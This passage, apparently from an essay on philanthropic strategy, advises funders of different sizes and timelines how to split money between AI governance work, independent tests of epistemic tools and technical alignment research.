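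Governance work suits lawyers, negotiators, security specialists and people legislators already trust. It has become more urgent now that company leaders have published specific proposals, because details that legislators settle early may be hard to change. It is also the better choice for anyone who thinks leaders understand the danger and are racing anyway, because an agreement each side can verify will then help more than another forecast.

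Independent tests of epistemic tools are a good purchase for a funder with a few hundred thousand dollars, because they are cheap and can guide both users and regulators. Paying for another AI adviser makes sense only if the team is unusually good or a government has agreed to try it. A funder with tens of millions has more reason to support epistemic AI, technical alignment and governance together, since they fail in different ways and each is less useful without the others. That funder can then shift money towards whichever seems to be holding the others back.

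How a funder should divide her money also depends on when she expects the critical decisions. If she expects them within a year, she should put most of it into governance and urgent safety work. If she expects them in two to four years, she can reasonably invest heavily in epistemic AI, provided that each grant depends on evidence that people use the tool and make better judgments because of it.
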